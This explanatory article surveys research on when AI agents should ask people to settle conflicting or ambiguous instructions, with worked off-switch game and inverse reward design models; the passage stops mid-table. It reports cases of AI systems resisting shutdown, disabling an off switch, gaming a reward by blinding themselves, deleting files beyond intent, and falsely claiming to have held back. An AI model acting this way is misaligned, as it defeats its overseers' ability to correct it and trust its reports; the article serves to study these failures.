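# Human Decisions Where an AI's Objectives Conflict or Its Specification Is Ambiguous

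## What it means for a person to settle an AI's conflict or ambiguity

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to other software, that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending e-mail, editing files or booking travel. People describe these tasks in ordinary language, which leaves much unspecified. The companies that train the systems add goals and rules that may conflict with the user's request or with one another. One common proposal is for the system to bring such cases to a person, whose choice settles them. Whether this prevents harm depends partly on the person's judgement, but several things must also go right before the person hears of the problem, and one must go right afterwards.

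*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of whether agents recognise when not to act, gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Clean up my Gmail." The user might want the agent to archive old messages, delete them, or unsubscribe from newsletters. All three readings are sensible, but they have different results. A search will find an archived message but may not find a deleted one, and unsubscribing leaves the old mail where it was. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a more serious case in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes every file on it.

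### The terms

A *specification* is everything that directs what a system does: the reward (the numerical score the system is trained to increase), the training data, the written rules and the user's request. A request to "clean up" leaves open whether to delete anything, but a written rule may forbid deletion, and past training may have given the agent a habit of deleting or not deleting. According to Analytics India Magazine, a DeepMind team distinguishes the designer's wishes, the blueprint that engineers build from and the resulting behaviour. A human decision is useful mainly where the blueprint fails to capture the designer's wishes.

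A *proxy objective* is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it matches what they want only in some situations. For example, the number of unread messages is a fair proxy for a tidy mailbox until an agent marks everything as read. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes. The robot might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any.

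An *objective conflict* is a case in which satisfying one goal or instruction means failing another. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to empty a mailbox by tonight when the employer's rules require staff to keep all client correspondence in it.

*Underspecification* means that the specification fits two or more courses of action with different outcomes, as with the Gmail request. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for requests that lack a necessary piece of information, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both as underspecification, and sorts the gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do. The wider sense is more useful for asking when a person should decide, since a person can repair either kind of gap. Missing constraints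 are probably the hardest to spot, because a request looks complete if nobody wrote down that, for example, a folder is off limits.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct, and they distinguish it from a loss of ability, in which the system gets stuck or acts at random. In the best-known case, which came from other researchers, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, rather than to the coin. One of Shah and colleagues' own examples bears directly on human decisions. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then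 does a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking a question before answering, even when no information was missing.

*Harmful extrapolation* means carrying a goal into a new situation in a way that does damage and that the people who set the goal would reject. Suppose a user has let an agent delete promotional mail for months. An airline then sends a ticket in an email with the same bright layout, and the agent deletes that too. Amodei and colleagues trace "bad extrapolations from limited samples" to cases where designers can judge the right behaviour, for instance by consulting a human, but doing so often would take too many resources. Goal misgeneralisation can be harmless, as the question "What's 6?" shows. Harmful extrapolation can also occur without a learned goal, as when a filter applies a hand-written rule too widely.

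### Conflicts and ambiguities ask different things of a person

The Gmail request has one goal, and the user normally knows which reading of "clean up" is right. The answer tells the agent what the user wants, and nobody loses by it. With the client correspondence, the user may understand both demands perfectly and still be unable to have both. Whoever answers has to give something up, and it may not be theirs to give up, since a user has no obvious standing to waive the employer's rule. So it matters a great deal who the agent asks in a conflict, while that question hardly arises when the only doubt is about what the user meant.

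Conflicts can also be settled without a person at the moment of decision, through a *priority order*, which is a ranking, fixed in advance, of whose instructions or which goals win. OpenAI ranks its own root-level rules first, followed by its system-level instructions, the instructions of developers who build on its models, those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. A priority order does little to resolve an ambiguity, because an agent can know that the user's instruction governs and still not know what the instruction means.

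Conflict and ambiguity are not always easy to tell apart. As an example of irreconcilable constraints, Liu and colleagues describe a user who announces a trip *to* Paris on a certain date and asks for a flight departing *from* Paris that day. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but most people would suspect that the user got one word wrong. In that case, the user has a single goal and the request is ambiguous about what it is. Liu and colleagues exclude cases in which a user knowingly overrides a default, such as by asking for a message to be sent despite the usual policy. They argue that an unusual wish is still coherent, and that an agent that treats it as a contradiction will refuse too much.

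### What a system can do

A system whose objectives conflict or whose specification is ambiguous has four options: it can choose silently, take a cautious action that would be acceptable under every reading, ask a person, or stop.

Choosing silently means acting on one reading without telling anyone that there were others. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no recognition of the gap. Stating an assumption falls between asking and choosing silently. It improves on silence when the product is a report, because the reader can see the assumption and ask for another version. It helps much less when the agent has already done something that may be hard to reverse, such as deleting everything in a folder.

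The cautious course for the mailbox might be to move likely clutter into a new folder and leave it there. Amodei and colleagues would have their robot throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. But this approach works only if a cautious course exists, and in a true conflict no course satisfies both demands. The system must also have identified the right readings of its instructions, because its caution won't account for any it overlooked.

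A *clarification request* is a question the system asks about what is wanted before it acts. Pu and colleagues write that asking interrupts the person, delays the work, and reduces trust when the questions become excessive. On their account, an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, and otherwise proceeds.

Stopping isn't always safe, though it looks like the safest of the four and OpenAI makes it the default where two of its root-level principles conflict. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly ceases to act while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. An agent that cancels one flight and halts before booking the next leaves its user without a flight. For this reason, among others, Liu and colleagues give an agent credit for holding back only if it refuses or asks explicitly. An agent that goes quiet leaves the user unaware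 that a decision is needed.

### Tie-breaks and permission prompts

A person can take part in a decision in two ways. In a *human tie-break*, the person sees the courses of action that the specification does not decide between, such as archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, and chooses one. In a *permission prompt*, the person approves or rejects a single action that the system proposes, such as deleting 4,000 messages, without being shown any alternatives.

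The permission prompt puts more of the work on the person. To answer well, the user has to notice that deletion was only one reading of the request, think of archiving unaided, and judge that it would be better. Someone who asked for a clean mailbox may well assume that removing 4,000 messages is what they requested, especially once approving has become a habit. A refusal rules out deletion for now, but it doesn't show whether the user wants the mail archived, wants fewer newsletters, or has changed their mind altogether.

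Permission prompts are still useful when the request is clear and the worry is its consequences, since there may be no second option to show. If a user asks an agent to post their salary details to a company channel, Liu and colleagues want the agent to flag the risk and seek explicit confirmation. If the request is ambiguous, they want the agent to point out the ambiguity. Evidence about one kind of question therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other, and researchers do not always distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues, for example, count both requests for information and requests for permission as clarification.

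Tie-breaks also have a weakness, because the system usually writes the list of options. If the list includes "delete" and "unsubscribe" but not "archive", the person chooses freely, but from a list that lacks an option they may want. An open question ("What do you mean by clean up?") avoids this problem but requires the person to come up with the options.

### Five conditions

For a human decision to prevent a harmful choice that the system would otherwise have made, five things have to hold:

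1. The system notices the conflict or ambiguity.
2. It asks before acting.
3. It waits for the answer.
4. It receives a good answer.
5. It follows that answer.

All five conditions must hold, so the process can fail often even if each condition is usually met. If, for illustration, each condition held 90% of the time given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold in $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of cases. When a condition fails, the system may still guess right and avoid harm, but the person will have had no part in preventing it.

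An AI may settle an ambiguity without asking because it didn't notice the ambiguity, or because it noticed and didn't ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) examines noticing and asking separately in language models, first by having a model judge whether a query is ambiguous, then by giving it the same query directly and observing whether it asks for clarification. A system that cannot detect ambiguity needs a better grasp of the task, whereas one that detects it and carries on may need different incentives in training.

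"Before acting" also needs care, because an agent often has to investigate before it can discover a problem. Liu and colleagues divide an agent's tools into those that look things up, those that verify, and those that commit, or change something. If the user said a meeting was at two and the calendar has it at three, opening the calendar is harmless and may be the only way to discover the discrepancy. The agent asks in time if it asks before the first committing step that depends on the answer. Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for when an agent acts first and then claims to have held back.

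*Deference* is a system's policy of waiting for a person's decision and following it. Waiting is complicated because circumstances keep changing. New mail arrives and colleagues move files, so an answer that was right when the person gave it may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Following can go wrong if the agent disobeys the decision or applies it too broadly. If the user says "yes, delete those" and the agent then deletes similar messages every week, it has turned a decision about one case into a rule, which is another example of harmful extrapolation.

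The quality of the answer depends on the question as well as the person. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, treat knowing when to ask and knowing how to ask as two skills, since a vague question may not recover the missing information. The person must be attentive and have relevant knowledge and some concern for whoever will bear the consequences. A user who is content to see a third party harmed can give a clear answer that makes matters worse.

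Meeting all five conditions protects only against choosing the wrong course. An agent told to archive an account can still archive the wrong one. OpenAI lists such execution errors as a separate risk, in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers every step. A mathematical model can show what follows from its assumptions, such as how reliable a person must be for an AI to do better by waiting for their decision. It cannot show that real people are that reliable, or that a real system weighs the options as assumed. In experiments with small learning agents, researchers control the training, so they know which goal they intended and can see what the agent pursues when the situation changes. It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger systems.

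Tests of language models measure whether a model notices a problem and asks about it, in cases where the researchers have planted the problem and know the right response. Their evidence about the remaining steps depends on who replies, if anyone does. Huang and colleagues send no reply, and estimate the value of an answer from runs in which the agent had the full instructions from the start. Pu and colleagues use a simulated user, itself a language model, that knows the information they removed from the task. This is a fair way to measure the value of a good answer, but it assumes that the agent will get one.

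Experiments on human deciders address that gap. They can compare people's choices with a known correct answer and measure *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, though the stakes are usually lower than in working life. Field studies of other professions have real stakes and time pressure, but less control over other differences between cases. Records of deployed agents come closest to the situation in question. In principle, researchers can use them to estimate the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or automated, blocks. But a log records the click on "approve" and seldom what the user had wanted, so somebody has to judge afterwards which of the approved actions were harmful.

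## Mathematical models of when a system should defer to a fallible person

Waiting for a person's decision helps an AI only if that decision is likely to be better than what the AI would have done alone, and people make mistakes. Much of the mathematical work on this trade-off builds on a small game in which a robot can let a human switch it off. The game assumes that the robot has noticed it might be wrong and will obey the human's answer. The remaining questions are whether the robot should wait at all and how reliable the human must be for waiting to be worthwhile.

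### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The robot is considering one action, such as deleting 4,000 messages from a mailbox. The action's value to the human is $U$, which is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The human knows $U$ but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values. The robot's objective is to maximize value to the human.

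The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, which yields $U$.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can wait, which means showing the human the proposed action. The human then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Without the human, the robot does best to act if the expected value $E[U]$ is positive and to switch off if it is negative, so deciding alone is worth $\max(E[U], 0)$. Let $p(U)$ be the chance that the human allows an action whose true value is $U$. Waiting is then worth $E[p(U)U]$, and the value of deferring is the difference:

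$$\Delta = E[p(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is zero or more and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$. This is at least $E[U]$, because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$, and at least 0, because $\max(U,0)$ is never negative. Hence $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

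The result depends on the human's choice being connected to $U$. If lightning tripped the off switch instead of a person, the action would go ahead with some fixed probability $p$, waiting would be worth $p\,E[U]$, and the robot could always do at least as well by deciding alone.

In this game the human answers a permission prompt, and a refusal leaves everything as it was. Asking the human to break a tie between actions could be worth more, since the answer may lead to a better action instead of none. The game also has only one human with one $U$, so it fits ambiguity about what a user wants better than a conflict between a user and an employer, where the same deletion may have positive value for one and negative value for the other.

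### Two worked cases

Suppose the robot puts the chance that the messages are junk at 0.7, in which case deleting them is worth +10. With probability 0.3 some of them matter, and deletion is worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. A perfect human would allow the good deletion and stop the bad one, which makes waiting worth 7. A human who gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whatever the truth, makes it worth

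$$7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e.$$

This is more than 1 as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the person only needs to do slightly better than a coin flip.

Now suppose the robot has read more of the mail and puts the chance of junk at 0.95. Acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the limit on $e$ falls to about 0.095. Waiting for someone who errs one time in five is now worth 7.4, which is less than acting, whereas at 70% confidence it was worth 4.4 against 1 for acting.

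| Chance that deletion is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | $7 - 13e$ | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | $9.5 - 10.5e$ | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | 0.020 |

The highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile falls as the system's confidence rises, because there is less harm left to prevent. A perfect veto saves an average of 6 at 70% confidence, 1 at 95% and only 0.2 at 99%, while each mistaken refusal still loses 10. Greater potential harm raises the limit. If a bad deletion did 200 units of harm instead of 20, acting at 95% confidence would be worth −0.5, and waiting would be better than switching off at error rates up to about 0.49.

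Deferring to a fallible person can reduce harm even when it lowers expected value. At 95% confidence, the person who errs one time in five cuts the chance of a harmful deletion from 5% to 1%, but leaves the mailbox's owner worse off on average by refusing useful deletions. If stopping is harmless, as the game assumes, a veto over something the robot would otherwise have done can only reduce harm.

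If the chance of junk is only 0.5, deletion is worth −5 on average, so a robot deciding alone should switch off. Waiting for the person is worth $5 - 15e$, which is better than switching off if $e$ is below a third. But any harmful deletion then happens because the person allowed it, whereas the robot alone would have deleted nothing.

### Two kinds of error, and the cost of asking

A person need not reject good actions and allow bad ones at the same rate. A nervous supervisor may refuse anything unfamiliar, and a busy one may approve nearly everything. Let $r$ be the chance that the person rejects a good action, $m$ the chance that they allow a bad one (so that the catch rate is $1-m$) and $c$ the cost of asking. If the action brings a gain $G$ with probability $q$ and otherwise a loss $L$, waiting beats acting when

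$$(1-q)(1-m)L > q\,r\,G + c.$$

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the good they block plus the value lost by asking, $c$. For the mailbox, the condition is $6(1-m) > 7r + c$ at 70% confidence and $1-m > 9.5r + c$ at 95%. Before subtracting $c$, a person who catches half of the bad deletions ($m = 0.5$) and refuses a tenth of the good ones ($r = 0.1$) adds 2.3 to the expected value at 70% confidence and lowers it by 0.45 at 95%.

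Asking a busy supervisor who approves everything never changes the outcome, so it only wastes $c$. With a nervous supervisor, even one who catches every bad deletion, waiting is a net loss at 95% confidence if they refuse more than about 10.5% of good deletions. Measuring these rates in real people requires experiments.

The loss from interrupting a person matters most when the system is confident. At 95% confidence, even a flawless person isn't worth consulting if that loss exceeds 1. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original game's main results require feedback to be free.

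Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person's errors depend on the stakes. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action with probability

$$p(U) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ measures unreliability. At $\beta = 0$ the person is always right, and as $\beta$ grows their answers approach coin flips. Mistakes are common when $U$ is near zero and rare when a lot depends on the answer. With $\beta = 10$, this person refuses a deletion worth +10 about 27% of the time but allows one worth −20 only 12% of the time. Waiting for them is worth about 4.4 at 70% confidence, well above the 1 from acting, and about 6.8 at 95%, well below the 8.5.

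If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value of deferring becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[p'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $p'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides came at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show them an off switch.

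Assuming that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise is optimistic, because people can fail to see a large danger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both this assumption and the bell curve, and makes the human's type uncertain. Before the robot moves, chance determines $U$ and then whether the human is rational and picks the better answer, or "anti-rational" and picks the worse one. The robot observes neither $U$ nor the human's type. Because there are only two possible answers, any pattern of mistakes amounts to some probability of picking the worse one, so the model covers a tired person as well as a malicious one.

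The robot then needs only five numbers: the chance that $U$ is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the chance that the human is rational in each case. In the symbols above, waiting is worth $q(1-r)G - (1-q)mL$, with $G$ and $L$ now standing for averages. (The printed theorem mistakenly uses the chance of a rational human in the loss term, while the proof correctly uses the chance of an anti-rational one.) A designer therefore doesn't need the robot's full probability distribution over $U$ or a formula for human error, though the two rationality figures may be hard to obtain.

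Wängberg and colleagues also treat the game as one where the players can conflict, even though the robot's purpose is to benefit the human. If the robot's estimate of the human's rationality is low enough, it will not let the human decide what is good for them.

### What happens as the system learns

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the human's decision has to accept it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead study a robot that hears an order and then decides whether to follow it. In each of many rounds, the robot estimates the human's preferences from the orders so far and picks the best action according to that estimate. They measure the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its "autonomy advantage" (the extra value it obtains over a robot that always obeys).

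"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The paper gives the example of a car that should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. The robot also becomes less obedient as its estimate of what the human wants improves, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. In the paper's simulations, the robot's advantage over an always-obedient one is eventually larger when the human is erratic, but it grows more slowly because erratic orders reveal less about what the human wants.

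Milli and colleagues treat this decline in obedience as necessary for the system to do better than the human could. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers it a defect. His objection, the "problem of fully updated deference," is that uncertainty makes a system defer only while it can still learn from the person's answer. Once it has learned all it can, an order to stop doesn't change its estimate, so the system goes ahead anyway.

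This can happen even when the system is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. If no answer could change the robot's 70% confidence in the mailbox case, acting would be worth 1, and waiting would be worth less whenever there was any chance of a refusal.

The off-switch game supports the objection. The value of deferring shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty does, and a robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone less than perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot might stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Their robot learns about $U$ only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about $U$ from that source, and only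 then decide whether to act.

One reply is that a system that has learned correctly overrides only mistaken orders, so the human loses nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that knows exactly what the human values may still lack information the human has, and a veto remains valuable as long as the robot lacks that information.

A designer could also keep the system uncertain on purpose, but in their simulations the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has many actions to choose among. Inverse reward design tries to produce uncertainty that the evidence supports by treating a written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted.

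The argument that a system can rightly ignore an order if it has correctly learned a person's preferences is sound on its own terms, but it does little to reassure the person who controls the off switch. When the system ignores an order, that person cannot tell from the outside whether it has learned their preferences well or badly.

### When the system's own model is wrong

The system decides whether to wait using its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that the messages are junk is 0.7, the robot estimates it at 0.95, and the person errs one time in five. The robot calculates an expected value of 7.4 for waiting and 8.5 for acting, so it acts. Using the true probability, waiting is worth 4.4 and acting is worth 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states more generally that deference requires the agent to have calibrated uncertainty about its objective and to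 treat the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective, and that deference weakens if either condition fails.

Milli and colleagues tested the effect of a related error by giving their simulated robot the wrong list of features that the human might care about. With irrelevant features added, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed one that always obeyed. With relevant features missing, it obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose that the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model, given each order on its own, would have led it to comply. If the model often would not have, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved performance when features were missing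 and did not reduce it in the long run when none were.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that no such repair is enough. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's reward while trying to maximise it. Carey's example has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot's reward function gives +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because its reward function values that action at 2 or 54, both more than 1. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average.

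Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot values stopping at 0 and carrying on at 54. Better information about the human's preferences doesn't help either, because the robot can be quite sure which preferences the human has and still attach the wrong value to them.

Carey then tries several patches:

- Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown works, and gives the human a policy worth 0.9, but only if the robot has no way around the place where the switch takes effect.
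- A large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down as well, so nothing useful happens.
- Compensating the robot so that it is exactly indifferent to shutdown is fragile, because a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch tips the balance.

He also considers letting the human decide whenever the robot is indifferent. But a robot compensated in this way is indifferent whenever shutdown is an option, so it would defer constantly and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

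Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. He also gives a counterexample to the ten-order check, in which a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check, and performs the bad action from then on.

These constructed examples show that an incentive to defer does not guarantee protection against such faults, but they can't be used to estimate how often real systems contain them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether this behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. But the two sides are largely answering different questions. Milli and colleagues ask how a robot should treat orders if its model is right or nearly right, while Carey asks what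 protects people when the model is badly wrong, which is the situation an off switch mainly exists for. In practice they are not so far apart, since Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience for now.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the objective instead of deriving it from the system's uncertainty. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single numerical reward can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper instead proposes separate rewards in a fixed ranking, with those for shutdown, tampering and catastrophic actions ahead of the reward for the task. This ranking would keep a fully informed system deferring, but somebody still has to specify the safety rewards correctly, so it reduces Carey's worry without eliminating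 it.

### When the person and the system know different things

The original game gives the human all the relevant knowledge. In practice, an agent may have read files its user has never opened, and the user may know things the agent doesn't. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, lists conditions under which a CIRL agent would reliably shut down when it should. These include that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed, but few real settings would meet both conditions.

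Garber and colleagues analyze what happens when the person and the AI each have only some of the relevant information. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

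| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, because legacy code then also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3. Consulting the user every time is therefore a mistake here, even though the user is perfectly rational.

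If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In an example with three operating systems, Garber and colleagues find that the assistant should always wait when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should wait for only one of the two types of code. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 by letting the assistant act alone more often.

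That guarantee of improvement holds only if the user considers when the assistant chooses to wait. If the user ignores this, giving them better information can lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about, in which case the policy with the highest payoff might not be the one people want.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it without seeing which the agent chose. A correction happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot leave the human worse off. The first is that asking is a burden. The second is that whenever either player gains by changing its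 own behaviour, a shared quantity rises by the same amount. *The Oversight Game* presents these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, and existing agents may not meet them.

The simulated human doesn't know the agent's goal, and when it intervenes it picks at random among moves that avoid immediate danger. The pair still learned to complete the task without any safety violations. A person may therefore be a useful safeguard without knowing the right answer, if they can recognise a dangerous one and the agent asks at the right moments.

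Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how the option to ask a person can fail to prevent a dangerous action. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator on the floor can't see this. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so the retrieval's expected value to her is +49. She would intervene only if she put the chance above about 0.34, so if the robot asks, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot carries out the dangerous retrieval without asking.

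The operator reasons correctly from what she knows, but she mistakenly treats the question as a formality. If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know from the question alone to stop it, however safe she had thought the rack was. The robot can't be sure that she cares more about toppled stacks than about speed, but asking would be worthwhile if the probability that she does is above about 0.12.

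Tong finds two ways to solve this problem over repeated rounds. The operator can learn from watching stacks fall, which involves large losses, or the robot can accept a penalty for asking even while she still ignores it, so that she takes its later questions seriously. The exact results cover a single decision with two possible types on each side, and the best policy over many rounds remains an open problem. But the example applies directly to permission prompts. If an agent asks for approval of every retrieval, safe or not, the operator can't tell from the prompt which one is dangerous, and if she expects +49 she will approve them all.

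## Mathematical models of what to ask and how often

In the off-switch game, the robot has one proposed action and one possible question. A working agent could ask about thousands of details, but few people would answer that many questions. The agent needs to judge where its instructions are unreliable, which question would help most, and how rarely it can ask without serious risk. Researchers have modelled these problems separately, with different assumptions about the person who answers.

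### Reading a reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it can fail in situations they didn't think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer whose robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot behaves well on test maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. But the reward has no penalty for lava, so if the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

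Inverse reward design treats Alice's written reward as good evidence of what she wants on grass and dirt, where she saw how the robot behaved, but as no evidence about lava.

To make this precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, but she writes down a proxy, $\tilde w$. In the training environment $\tilde M$, this proxy produces behaviour with average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour is by her true standards:

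$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about her true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability the robot assigned to the weights $w$ before it read the reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over every proxy Alice could have written, which stops the formula from favouring weights just because they give every route a high score.

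The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever proxy Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z$. Her choice is equally likely whether the true reward per square of lava is −100 or 0, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change (assuming its initial beliefs about lava and the other terrains were independent).

The robot still has to decide what to do with this uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over all the candidates would ignore how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate weights $w_i$ and choose the route with the best worst case:

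$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

A more cautious version picks the worst candidate separately at each step. It did better in preliminary tests, probably because the sample then doesn't need a single candidate that contains the worst case for every terrain. Finding the worst case also requires a reference point, since rewards only have meaning relative to one another. For example, if the robot compares everything with its starting position, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure.

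In simulation, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot avoided the lava much more reliably than one that took the proxy literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava indicator and only 50 numerical readings for each square. All methods did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

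Another test resembles a proxy whose two parts stop agreeing. Two sensors always agreed about the terrain during training, but on the test maps one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised, which was acceptable under either reading.

The worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. Their simple model of the designer assumes that her mistakes are random rather than systematic, and it works only if the robot's candidate rewards include one close to the true reward.

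### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot can reach its target by a safe route with a penalty of 10 or by a shortcut across lava. The shortcut's penalty is 4 if lava is harmless and 54 if it isn't, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Asking Alice adds a penalty of $c$ and reveals whether lava is harmless.

| Policy | Cost if lava is harmless | Cost if lava is harmful | Average cost |
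|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that lava is harmless | 4 | 54 | 29 |
| Take the safe route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, then choose | $4 + c$ | $10 + c$ | $7 + c$ |

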